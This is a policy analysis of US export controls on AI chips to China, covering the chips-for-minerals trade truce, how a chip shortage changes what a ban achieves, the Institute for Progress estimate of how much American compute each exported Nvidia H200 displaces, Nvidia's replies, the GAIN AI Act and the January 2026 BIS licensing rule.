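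In December 2024, just after the Biden administration extended its chip controls to HBM, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, China responded to President Trump's new tariffs by requiring export licences for several rare earths. A few days later, the United States blocked sales of the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia made for China. The Chinese licensing rules soon left some carmakers short of magnets, and they had to stop production. When the US government promised in July to allow H20 sales again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly linked the decision to a deal on rare-earth magnets.

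That is probably the clearest exchange of chips for minerals so far. But each government restored something it had begun to withhold only three months earlier, so the United States gained little beyond the supply it had in March.

Something similar happened in the autumn. The United States extended its trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist, and China announced much wider controls on rare earths. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, then met in South Korea and agreed on a truce, and each side suspended its new measure for a year. China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The Straits Times reported that China's mineral controls had helped make the United States back down.

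In September 2026 the United States and China extended their trade truce by two months and agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and hold talks on AI, according to The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026). AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reported that China formally extended its side of the truce on 9 November. The extension included the pause on rare-earth export controls, according to Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

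Later that month, the United States introduced its controls on the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's Commerce Ministry said that they violated the two presidents' understandings, and it threatened countermeasures. China could easily have retaliated by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony end on 27 November, as scheduled. Instead, on 24 November, it extended the suspension to 10 January to match the rest of the truce.

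American officials can therefore tighten chip controls without always provoking an immediate cut in mineral supplies, though it is hard to tell from one case how far this holds. Xi wants stable relations before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027, and China had probably planned the extension in advance. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but could escalate if Washington's next move went further.

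Trump had also just lobbied Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, a leading supporter of chip sales to China, as chief executive. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought this had reassured Beijing that Trump believes in technology exports to China. If Wilder is right, China has less reason to make concessions to get chips, since it can expect Trump to favour sales anyway.

Minerals also give more leverage than chips in a short negotiation. A return of China's export controls on minerals could halt production of everything from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets, according to Alternet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026). A factory has to stop when it runs out of a magnet it needs, whereas a Chinese AI company that can't buy new accelerators keeps using its old ones and falls behind gradually.

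The shortage makes an offer of chips more valuable to Chinese companies, because they can't easily get comparable ones elsewhere. But it also makes the offer less attractive for the United States, because American buyers may have to wait longer if chips are sold to China. The Chinese government has discouraged companies from buying the H20 and H200, so it is unlikely to give up much for them.

### A worked example

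An invented example shows how a shortage changes the results of a ban. Suppose chipmakers outside the rival country produce 10 units of compute a year. The home side, meaning the country imposing the ban and its friends, buys 8, and the rival buys 2. The rival also makes 0.5 units itself.

| Case | Home side gets | Rival gets | Ratio | Chipmakers sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 8 | 2.5 | 3.2 to 1 | 10 |
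| Ban, with fixed supply and a shortage | 10 | 0.5 | 20 to 1 | 10 |
| Ban, with fully elastic supply | 8 | 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 8 |

If supply is fixed, home buyers buy the 2 units that the rival no longer can, and the chipmakers sell as much as before. If supply is fully elastic, home buyers already get all the units they want at the going price, so the factories stop making the rival's 2 units and the chipmakers lose a fifth of their sales.

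The rival loses the same 2 units with or without the shortage, but the shortage means the home side gets more compute and the chipmakers avoid the cost of the ban.

The value of those extra units depends on the purpose of the control. If the home side wants the largest lead, 20 to 1 is better than 16 to 1. If it wants to keep the rival from training a dangerous military system that needs a full unit of compute, the extra units make no difference, because the rival has only 0.5 either way.

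These figures also cover only one year's purchases, and chips last for several years. If both sides had bought freely for three years before the ban, the home side would already have 24 units and the rival 7.5. After the first year of the ban, the totals would be 34 to 8 (about 4.3 to 1) with fixed supply and 32 to 8 (4 to 1) with elastic supply, compared with 3.2 to 1 without the ban. Withholding chips therefore takes years to have its full effect, and the shortage adds little to that effect at first.

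Even with fixed supply, the ban costs the chipmakers nothing only if home buyers are waiting to buy at least 2 more units at the current price. If home buyers already had all the chips they wanted at that price, the chipmakers would have to lower it to sell them the 2 extra units.

Nvidia's other customers could probably absorb the chips China would have bought. Nvidia's forecasts for fiscal 2028 imply unmet demand of a little over $100 billion, while TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put Chinese demand at $40 billion to $50 billion if supply were unlimited. The comparison is rough because the two estimates cover different periods and partly different chips.

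Over one to three years, chipmakers can build more factories. If they could eventually meet all demand, the export ban would start to reduce their sales and would no longer leave more chips for domestic buyers.

### If home buyers would have outbid the rival

The example assumes that the rival would have bought 2 units without a ban. In a shortage it might have bought fewer, because richer or better-connected buyers at home would have taken some first.

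Suppose the rival could have secured only 1 unit. Without controls, the home side would have 9 units and the rival 1.5, a ratio of 6 to 1. The ban still leads to 10 and 0.5, but it moves only 1 unit instead of 2. If home buyers would have taken everything anyway, the result is 10 to 0.5 with or without the ban. A severe shortage can therefore make a control cheap but also leave it with almost no effect.

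American cloud companies have enormous budgets, so they might well outbid Chinese companies for scarce chips. But Nvidia doesn't sell only on price. It also looks for customers with sites and funding ready, and large Chinese technology companies could have both. Nvidia also sold many H20s to China in 2024, when better chips were already scarce. Few other customers wanted the H20, though, so those sales are weaker evidence that Nvidia would sell China chips that other customers want.

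Competition for the H200 would be more direct. TechInsights expected additional Chinese demand to compete with demand from Nvidia's existing customers, and buyers around the world to bid against one another for limited chips and memory. This could let Nvidia raise prices enough to cover the US government's 25% share of the proceeds, or more. Exports might then hurt American companies even if they got as many chips as before, because each chip would cost more. So even in a shortage, a ban can cost Nvidia money by keeping prices lower.

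The effect of an export control is the difference between the chips a rival gets and the chips it would have got without the control. Nobody can observe what the rival would have got, so estimates that attribute all of China's missing chips to the ban are probably too high.

### What the controls have cost Nvidia

Nvidia's experience with the H20 shows how expensive a control can be when the withheld chips have few other buyers. In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, about a tenth of its revenue, before the government imposed the licence requirement (Nvidia, 2025). It could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. It wrote off $4.5 billion, less than the $5.5 billion it had first expected (Fortune, *Nvidia manages sales beat despite China restrictions hanging over AI chip giant*, 2025). The write-off cut the quarter's gross margin from about 71% to 61%. For the following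 quarter, Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 sales, or 15% of the total revenue it would otherwise have earned.

Other accelerators were in short supply at the time, but customers who could buy faster chips had little use for the H20. Nvidia (2025) reported in August that one customer outside China did buy about $650 million worth, which allowed the company to reverse $180 million of the write-off.

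The timing made the loss worse. Nvidia had already made or ordered the chips, so it couldn't use their wafers and memory for anything else. According to *U.S. Tightens Grip on AI Chips*, a 2025 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the H20 has the same architecture as the H200. With several months' notice, Nvidia could perhaps have made more H200s instead and sold them elsewhere.

Other customers soon made up for the missing revenue. In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia sold no H20s to Chinese customers, yet its revenue rose 56% from a year earlier, to $46.7 billion. According to Fortune (2025), the company forecast $54 billion for the next quarter without counting H20 sales to China, which Kress thought could add as much as $5 billion. Revenue that quarter was $57 billion.

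A year later, Nvidia's revenue had doubled. Its $108 billion forecast for the quarter to October 2026 excluded sales of data-centre processors in China (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist*, 2026), and the company beat it by almost $8 billion. Its $130 billion forecast for the next quarter also excludes China (Wraight, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*, 2026), but it includes an extra week, which makes growth look slightly faster than it is (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

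Kress's statement that supply limits Nvidia's growth is better evidence that the controls cost the company little than its record revenue, which might have been even higher with Chinese customers. If Nvidia is already selling nearly everything it can make, new customers would mostly change who gets the chips and perhaps what they pay. *U.S. Tightens Grip on AI Chips* similarly reports that the first controls did little harm to American chipmakers because demand exceeded supply. Later controls cost more, and AMD expected to lose $800 million when the 2025 restrictions covered the chip it made for China.

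American policy accounts for only part of the missing Chinese revenue, since Beijing has also discouraged purchases. But the US government gives up income when it blocks a sale. A 25% share of the $40 billion to $50 billion that TechInsights estimated would be $10 billion to $12.5 billion, though exports on that scale would have required far more supply than Nvidia had to spare.

Huang's support for sales to China also suggests that Nvidia thinks losing the market would do it some harm, even while it has more orders than it can fill. It may expect the shortage to end, or fear that Chinese competitors will win these customers permanently. These losses would not appear in its 2026 results.

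The cost of restricting the H20 is therefore a poor guide to the cost of restricting the H200 or Blackwell chips, which American companies also want. In a shortage, restricting those chips is likely to cost Nvidia little in the short run, especially if the government announces the control before production begins.

### The argument that scarcity strengthens the controls

The argument is mainly about denial, and it has four premises:

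1. Exports take chips from home buyers. Each sale to the rival causes supply diversion: it uses chips or factory capacity that would otherwise have served a buyer at home.
2. The rival cannot replace the chips it loses with its own.
3. Little leaks. Smugglers and foreign data centres provide the rival with only a small amount of controlled computing power.
4. Compute decides AI capability, so a side with much more of it will have clearly better AI.

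The first three can go into the worked example. Let *r* be the share of the withheld chips that ends up with home buyers, *m* the rival's additional production and *ℓ* the leakage, both in units of compute. After the ban, the two sides have:

$$\text{Home} = 8 + r(2 - \ell) \qquad \text{Rival} = 0.5 + m + \ell$$

If the premises hold completely, *r* is 1, *m* and *ℓ* are 0, and the result is 10 to 0.5. If home buyers take none of the withheld chips, *r* is 0 and the result is 8 to 0.5. If the rival makes 1 more unit, the result is 10 to 1.5, and the home side's lead falls from 20:1 to less than 7:1.

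If 1 unit leaks, the home side has 9 units and the rival has 1.5, a ratio of 6 to 1. In a shortage, a leaked chip reduces the home side's lead more than an additional chip that the rival makes itself, because the leak also leaves a home buyer without a chip.

The formula leaves out the premise about capability. If the rival learned to do the same work with a tenth of the compute and the home side did not, the rival's 0.5 units would do the work of 5, and a lead of 20 to 1 would shrink to 2 to 1.

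Only the premise about domestic buyers requires a shortage. If that premise is false, a ban still denies chips to the rival, but chipmakers lose sales and domestic buyers gain nothing. Even in a severe shortage, a ban denies the rival little compute if the rival can make enough chips itself or get them through leakage. A shortage can also affect the other premises, because foreign chipmakers with full order books can't easily supply the rival, while high prices make smuggling more profitable.

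## When a chip sold abroad is a chip lost at home

An export leaves home buyers with fewer chips only if they would otherwise have received that chip, or another one made with the same parts or machines. The most detailed public method for judging this comes from the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Supply diversion, by its definition, happens in either of these cases:

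- Chinese orders use up finished chips that American customers would have bought, so those customers wait longer.
- Production for China uses factory capacity that would otherwise have made equally good or better chips for American customers.

The definition closely follows a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule from January 2026, which requires sellers to certify that their exports to China won't reduce American supply. "American customers" means those who use the chips in the United States or to serve people there. An American cloud company's data centre in Norway wouldn't count if all its users were European.

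The institute is on the restrictive side of the debate. Its 2025 report, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, described H200 sales as a substantial departure from the policy of denying powerful AI chips to rivals. Asia Times' *America's chip export controls are working* (2026) quoted that report approvingly. The institute wrote its own 2026 report to help officials put "America First" policies on compute into practice. It suggests that officials consider counting uncertainty against approval when an applicant can't provide the information they ask for. Still, the institute did not find strong evidence of supply diversion in every case, and it presented its main calculation as a maximum.

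### Finished chips and future chips

Nvidia can't take the memory out of a finished H200 and put it into a newer chip. If it exports one from stock, American buyers lose at most that one H200, and they lose nothing if none of them wanted it. If the H200 hasn't been made yet, its memory, wafer and packaging could still go into a better chip, so American buyers can lose more.

Both cases came up in the winter of 2025–26. Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025). About 100,000 of the chips in stock were GH200s, which combine the same kind of GPU with an Nvidia CPU. To fill every order, Nvidia would have had to make another 1.3 million. It had made about 250,000 by early March 2026, when it paused production because Beijing had not approved imports. Later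 that month, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said production was restarting, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026).

### Unit rivalry and capacity rivalry

Two chips are in unit rivalry if they need exactly the same part. The H200 and the B200 both use eight-layer stacks of HBM3e memory, the generation before HBM4, so a stack used in an H200 can't be used in a B200. Nvidia decides how to split its stacks between the two chips, and it can move stacks from one to the other without asking a supplier to change anything.

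Two chips are in capacity rivalry when they need different parts that are made on largely the same machines. The Institute for Progress sets the threshold at roughly 70% shared equipment. TSMC has said that its advanced processes share 85% to 90% of their tools, and it regularly converts older lines to newer processes. If it keeps a line making H200s, it may have to postpone converting that line to the 3-nanometre process that Rubin needs.

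The institute's findings on how three leading chips compete with the H200 come to this:

| Input | B200 | Google TPUv7 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | Capacity | Capacity | Capacity |
| HBM | Unit | Unit | Capacity |
| CoWoS packaging | Capacity | Unit | Capacity |

Rubin uses HBM4, which doesn't work in an H200. But SK Hynix and Micron, which together hold nearly 80% of the HBM market, use the same production process for HBM3e and HBM4 memory layers. Samsung uses a different process for its HBM4 layers, though all three companies use similar machines to drill the vertical connections and stack the layers.

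The H200 competes less directly with Blackwell and Rubin for packaging. TSMC mounts the H200 on a single sheet of silicon wiring, using a version of CoWoS called CoWoS-S. Blackwell and Rubin use CoWoS-L, which embeds small silicon bridges in a cheaper material. The two versions share some equipment, but their wiring layers need different materials and steps.

Unit rivalry can affect American buyers quickly, while capacity rivalry takes longer. Memory makers negotiate volumes 6 to 12 months ahead, and customers often start discussing advanced wafers with TSMC two or three years ahead. A short production run of H200s would therefore mostly reduce Nvidia's own Blackwell output. If Nvidia booked extra capacity to keep making H200s, Google, Amazon or AMD might get less of it. A company such as xAI, which buys almost only Nvidia chips, has more to lose in the short term than one that can also rent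 Google's TPUs.

### The three conditions for losing capacity

The Institute for Progress sets three conditions, all of which must hold before new production for China costs American customers capacity:

1. The Chinese and American orders need at least one of the same inputs.
2. At least one of those shared inputs is scarce.
3. The inputs used for the Chinese order would otherwise have made chips for American customers.

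The H200 clearly meets the condition on shared inputs, at least for memory. Evidence of scarcity in 2026 is also strong. All three HBM makers had sold their output for the year, and Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand for 3-nanometre wafers was three times the available capacity, though that number may include some over-ordering. The H200 uses an older process, but industry sources expected the older lines to be full too, until at least mid-2026.

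Showing what the factories would have made instead is much harder. The institute points out that about 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and that American cloud companies were short of chips. Microsoft said in January 2026 that demand exceeded its supply. Amazon expected to have committed almost all its Trainium3 chips by mid-2026, and even Google's eight-year-old TPUs were fully in use.

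It also relies on what Nvidia did during the pause in March. The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Nvidia had moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to its newest chips. According to All About Industries' *Nvidia reportedly halts production of AI chips for China*, one of the Financial Times' sources said Nvidia should focus on what it could achieve with certainty, particularly while its more advanced products were scarce.

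The institute calls this direct evidence of a trade-off. It suggests that Nvidia saw the H200 and Rubin as competing for capacity, but the report relied on anonymous sources and included no quantities. The two chips also use different wafers and memory, so Nvidia could hardly have turned unfinished H200s into Rubins within a few weeks. It may mostly have changed what it planned to order in later months. The switch therefore supports the third condition but doesn't show how many chips American buyers lose for each H200 sold abroad.

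### What 100,000 H200s displace

In its estimate, the Institute for Progress assumes that the supply of HBM3e is completely fixed. An H200 has six stacks of HBM3e and a B200 has eight, so the memory in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s.

A B200 also has about 2.28 times the total processing performance (TPP) of an H200. The compute lost for each unit exported is therefore:

$$\frac{6}{8} \times \frac{36{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 0.75 \times 2.28 \approx 1.7$$

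In H100-equivalents, China would gain 100,000 and the United States would lose about 170,000. Using the same method, the institute calculates a loss of nearly 2 units with AMD's MI355X or Amazon's Trainium3 and about 2.6 with Microsoft's Maia 200. Those comparisons are rougher because the MI355X and the Trainium3 use a different 8-bit number format.

The result depends on memory being the bottleneck. Nvidia builds a B200 from two large dies and an H200 from one of about the same size. If logic wafers were the bottleneck, an H200 would displace only about half a B200, and the American loss would fall to 0.5 × 2.28, or about 1.1 units for each unit exported. That loss would barely exceed the Chinese gain, even if every wafer would otherwise have gone to an American customer.

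The loss could be larger if the memory makers could switch freely from HBM3e to HBM4. Rubin has about twice as much memory as the H200, and each bit of HBM4 takes up about a third more wafer area, so the wafers used for the memory in 100,000 H200s might be enough for about 37,000 Rubins. At Rubin's highest rating of 13 H100-equivalents, those Rubins would equal more than 450,000 H100s, but the rating is an upper limit and switching production takes months.

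A sale abroad may also only delay an American customer's chip. If memory production eventually catches up with demand, the customer gets the B200, perhaps a year later. That delay still hurts a company competing to train the next model, but less than never getting the chip.

### If supply isn't fixed

The figure of 1.7 assumes that every stack in an exported H200 would otherwise have gone into a B200 for an American buyer. Let *d* be the share of the inputs for which this is true. The remaining inputs would have gone to buyers in other countries or into products other than AI chips, or suppliers would never have made them without the Chinese orders. The American loss, *L*, for each unit of compute exported is then:

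$$L = 1.7 \times d$$

The United States loses as much compute as China gains when *L* is 1, which happens at *d* = 1/1.7, or about 0.59. At higher values of *d*, the United States loses more than China gains.

| 100,000 H200s exported | American loss (H100-equivalents) | Chinese gain |
|---|---|---|
| From stock, no American buyer wanted them | 0 | 100,000 |
| From stock, American buyers wanted all of them | 100,000 | 100,000 |
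| New, *d* = 0.5 | 85,000 | 100,000 |
| New, *d* = 0.59 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| New, *d* = 0.75 | 128,000 | 100,000 |
| New, *d* = 1 | 170,000 | 100,000 |

If the memory were divided like the world's existing AI compute, 75% would go to the United States, and *d* would be 0.75 if supply were fixed. If a fifth of the memory existed only because Chinese customers had ordered it, *d* would be 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, almost exactly the break-even point. If wafers are the bottleneck, the break-even point rises to about 0.88, and *d* is probably below that.

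A value of *d* above 0.59 seems likely for most of 2026, because memory makers couldn't add capacity quickly and American customers would have taken more Blackwells. It's less likely for orders placed two or three years ahead, because suppliers then have time to build new lines. If Japanese and European buyers also count as home buyers, *d* could be close to 1 in a severe shortage.

Exports can narrow the American lead even below the break-even point. In the earlier example, a ban that freed nothing for home buyers still raised their lead from 3.2:1 to 16:1. If all the freed memory goes into B200s, home buyers gain 3.4 units from the 2 withheld and their lead rises to 11.4 to 0.5, or about 23:1, though most of the increase from 3.2:1 comes from the rival's smaller supply.

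### The 700,000 H200s in stock

The Institute for Progress found only weak public evidence that selling Nvidia's existing stock would take chips from American customers. Nvidia's recorded sales of H100s and H200s outside China peaked at 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024. They fell to 127,000 a year later and 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to Blackwell. Customers were waiting for 3.6 million Blackwells while the H200s remained in stock.

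Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA Debunks Reports of H100/H200 AI GPUs Being Sold Out* that Nvidia had likewise said in September 2025 that it had more than enough H100s and H200s to fill every order without delay. Shortly before, Nvidia had given some listeners on an earnings call the impression that these chips were sold out. Notebookcheck attributed the contradiction to a lack of context. On the call, Nvidia was probably talking about chips that cloud companies had already installed, which were fully rented, while new ones were still for sale.

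Those rented chips make the case harder to judge. The median price for renting an H200 on demand rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 at the end of 2025, according to figures the institute cites from 28 cloud providers. At $4.00 an hour, a constantly rented H200 takes just over nine months to bring in $27,000, the price Nvidia was offering Chinese customers. The owner must also pay for servers, networking, electricity and a building, and long contracts usually cost less per hour than on-demand rentals. Even so, buying the chips looks like a good deal, which makes it puzzling that nobody took 700,000 of them.

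Power is one likely reason. A B200 uses about 1,000 watts, compared with about 700 for an H200, but it does around 1.6 times as much arithmetic per watt. A cloud company with a limited power connection may do better to wait for B200s and other Blackwell chips than to install H200s. In that case, exporting an H200 takes very little computing capacity away from the United States, even though every installed H200 is in use.

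Price also affects whether a chip sold to China would otherwise have found a buyer at home. Online, the H200 sold for about $30,000 to $34,000, but some large customers could reportedly get it for $17,000 to $19,000. A large customer that turned it down at $18,000 would not want it at $27,000, but a smaller company that had to pay $32,000 might. Small buyers are therefore the most likely to lose out when Nvidia sells its stock to China.

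Analysts disagreed about how much the exports would affect those buyers. In Network World's *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China* (2025), Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester expected most companies outside China to see little change in prices or waiting times. Manish Rawat of TechInsights thought waits for the H200 could grow to six to nine months, and that ordinary businesses, already Nvidia's lowest priority, would wait longest. Rawat assumed Chinese companies would quickly place large orders. They did, but Beijing then held back most of the imports.

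Under the institute's definition, supply diversion occurs if even one American customer would have bought a chip at the Chinese price. That standard suits a legal rule against any delay, but it does not measure how much compute the United States loses. If American buyers wanted only 5,000 of the 700,000 chips, exporting all of them would meet the definition, but the United States would lose less than 1% of the compute that China gained.

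Evidence of American demand has grown stronger since the report came out in March 2026. By November, contract prices for renting H100-generation chips had risen so steeply that some customers would probably have bought H200s at $27,000 if Nvidia had offered them. The case for treating exports from stock as harmless is therefore weaker at the end of 2026 than it was a year earlier.

### Packaging at Amkor and wafers from phones

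When Nvidia learned that the United States would grant licences to export H200s to China, it turned to the packaging company Amkor to package them, according to Chiam and colleagues. This relieved some of the demand on TSMC's own packaging lines. If packaging were the only scarce input and Amkor had idle lines, making these H200s would not have reduced the number of chips available to American buyers.

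An H200 packaged at Amkor still needs six stacks of HBM3e and a processor from TSMC. The estimate of 75,000 displaced B200s depends only on memory, so it stays the same wherever the H200s are packaged. Amkor might also have used those packaging lines for an American customer's chips, but this is impossible to check because, as the Institute for Progress notes, nobody has published Amkor's capacity.

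Suppose instead that Nvidia gets extra TSMC wafers for its H200s and a phone maker gets fewer. People may then wait longer for a new iPhone, but American AI companies have as many chips as before, so *d* would be zero for the question of who leads in AI. The BIS rule would probably still count this as a loss of capacity, because it covers any chip for American users made on a similar or newer process.

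This holds only if no AI company would have taken the wafers that the phone maker gave up. In 2026, TSMC was already favouring AI chips over phones. If it would otherwise have given the spare wafers to Google or Amazon, the H200 displaces an AI chip, even though the phone maker gave up the capacity. To find *d*, one has to know who would otherwise have received an input, which may not be the customer who used it last.

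The same reasoning applies to memory. The institute cites reports that Nvidia would make up to 40% fewer of some gaming GPUs to free memory for AI chips. That memory could supply some H200s without reducing American AI compute. But if Nvidia would have cut its gaming output anyway to make Blackwells, each H200 still uses memory that an American AI company could have had.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia denies that its sales to China reduce American supply. In December 2025, a spokesperson told Reuters that licensed sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers "will have no impact on our ability to supply customers in the United States", as BNN Bloomberg reported. It added that blocking all American exports would only help foreign competitors. In September, Mujtaba reported that Nvidia had also claimed H20 sales did not affect its other products.

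This position was reasonable at the end of 2025. Nvidia had 700,000 H200s that few other customers were ordering, and it planned to fill the first Chinese orders from that stock. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA H200 AI GPUs Witness Massive Demand In China*, Nvidia was also leaning towards adding production capacity for further orders. If Chinese demand leads suppliers to expand, American customers may benefit later, since the new lines can also make chips for them.

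Nvidia's denial is harder to accept for the H200s it made in 2026. Extra capacity for Nvidia adds to the world's supply only if the memory makers and TSMC have capacity to spare, and they had very little. Huang said in March that Nvidia would be short of Blackwells and Rubins. Nvidia may have meant only that it would deliver existing American orders on time, which it could do while still making fewer Blackwells than it would have without sales to China.

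In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview, the podcaster Patel asked how exports could keep the United States ahead if American companies were short of compute. Huang replied, "We've got Vera Rubin for the United States." He added that American labs hear about new chips first and get the first chance to buy them, and that energy is what limits American computing.

Reserving the best chip for American customers doesn't guarantee that they get as many as they want, because H200s for China can still use memory or factory lines. Huang's point about energy is stronger, because a general shortage of electricity would make *d* low. But in its forecasts later in 2026, Nvidia described its growth as limited by supply, which is hard to reconcile with his point.

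### The data that would decide it

For finished chips, BIS would need to know which American customers had asked for H200s, at what price, and how long they were waiting. Nvidia has this information, as well as the prices offered to Chinese and American customers over the previous six months, and the Institute for Progress recommends asking every applicant for both.

Nvidia has only some of the information needed to tell whether exporting a new chip leaves fewer for US buyers. Its purchase contracts would show how many stacks of HBM3e it had and whether it could have put them all into B200s, but only TSMC and the memory makers know who would have received the capacity Nvidia didn't use. BIS can ask them directly, since the rule lets it check an applicant's claims by any method it considers appropriate.

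Delivery records would provide another test of whether making H200s for China costs American customers chips. Nvidia started making them around the beginning of 2026, stopped by early March and announced a restart in mid-March. If American customers do lose chips, Blackwell deliveries should have slowed a few months after production began. The effect might be hard to see in totals, because the pause was short and Nvidia was increasing its output throughout. It would be easier to find in Nvidia's records of how it used each batch of memory.

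In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to October, or roughly 90,000 chips at $27,000 each. It then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

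Many of the chips in Hong Kong may have come from the old stock. But the 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made in early 2026 used enough memory for up to 187,500 B200s. To the extent that H200s sit in a warehouse, American buyers may have lost Blackwells without China gaining any compute. If Nvidia offered the stored chips to American companies at $27,000 each, their orders would show how much the United States loses when chips are exported from stock.

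## How the shortage entered export licensing

American officials used to judge chip export licences mainly by how powerful the chips were and who would use them. In 2025, members of Congress proposed that officials also consider whether an American company was still waiting for chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a version of this test to its licensing rules for China in January 2026.

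### The GAIN AI Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats, including Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, introduced the *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (GAIN AI Act) in the U.S. Senate. It covered companies seeking a licence to export advanced AI chips to "countries of concern" such as China. According to the legal news site Mondaq, these companies would have had to certify that they had offered the chips to American buyers first, had no backlog of American requests, and did not expect the export to create one.

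The strictness of this test would have depended on the market. Nvidia could have certified almost any sale when chips were plentiful, but in a shortage, a test that allows no backlog comes close to banning exports of any chip that American companies are waiting for, such as the B200. The H200 might have passed in late 2025, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock and few customers were ordering them. Nvidia would have had to offer those chips to American companies first, which would have shown how many of those companies wanted them.

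Banks argued that the bill put American companies ahead of China without hurting allies, saying it "will not restrict chip exports to our allies" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also supported the bill. MacKenzie noted in the group's article *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision* that the Trump administration had already reopened sales of the H20 and was considering the same for Blackwell chips.

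Nvidia replied in September 2025 that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world. It said the bill would solve a problem that did not exist and would restrict competition in every industry that uses mainstream computing chips. If no American customer ever waits because of an export, certifying this should be easy. But Nvidia had some reason to worry about the right of first refusal. It would have had to offer the chips to American companies before every sale, and those companies could have claimed an interest just to keep the chips from a Chinese competitor.

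Some of Nvidia's biggest customers took the other side. Microsoft publicly supported the bill, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff that it also supported the bill. Both companies would have gained from priority over Chinese buyers, and their support suggests that they expected the bill to get them more chips or better terms.

The Senate passed the bill by 77 votes to 20 in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Nvidia then led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, to remove the measure from the final version, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Congress dropped it in early December, at about the time President Trump announced that China could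 buy the H200.

The administration's H200 rule kept a weaker version of the idea. Senator Jim Banks's office later said that the rule contained the bill's core principles. But the rule doesn't require exporters to offer their chips to American companies first, and BIS can change it without asking Congress.

### What the January 2026 rule allows

The rule took effect on 15 January 2026. It moved some chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

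| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | No |

The limit on memory bandwidth matters because total processing performance (TPP) doesn't measure it. Without the limit, Nvidia could have paired an H200-class processor with much faster memory and sold China a far better chip for inference.

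An applicant must also make several certifications. Some concern security. For example, the buyer must not be a military user and must screen anyone who rents the chips from it. Others concern American supply. If an applicant neither provides the certifications nor promises to do so before export, BIS returns to the presumption of denial.

### The certifications on American supply

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule protects American buyers through two clauses in a single paragraph. Under the delay clause, the exporter won't fill a Chinese order if this would delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times". Under the foundry clause, production for China won't use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States.

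The delay clause covers more than AI chips. The Institute for Progress points out that "advanced-node" chips include logic made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below and some memory. Nvidia would therefore have to consider whether making H200s for China would delay its gaming GPUs and CPUs as well as its Blackwells. But the clause applies only to the exporter's own products. If Nvidia's order for H200s leaves Google with fewer TPUs, only the foundry clause can protect Google.

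The rule doesn't set a baseline or a method for measuring "normal lead times", which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. If American customers usually wait three months and a Chinese order makes them wait five, the exporter has clearly caused a delay. But after a year of shortage, Nvidia might say that a wait of five months or more had become normal. The Institute for Progress suggests that BIS ask how waiting times have changed over the past 24 months, which would make this argument harder to sustain.

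The foundry clause may not cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the most important bottleneck. A foundry normally means a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, as TSMC does. SK Hynix and Micron mostly make memory to their own designs, so a lawyer could argue that their factories fall outside the clause. Suppose Nvidia builds H200s with HBM that would otherwise have gone into Google's TPUs. The delay clause wouldn't apply because it doesn't cover Google's products, and under this narrow reading the foundry clause wouldn't apply either.

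John Moolenaar, the leading Republican on the House China committee and sponsor of the House version of the GAIN AI Act, read the rule more broadly. On the day it took effect, he wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the shortage of DRAM, the type of memory used to make HBM, was an "immediate challenge" under the new conditions. Bloomberg Government's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reported his argument that scarce memory would limit how many licences the department could grant.

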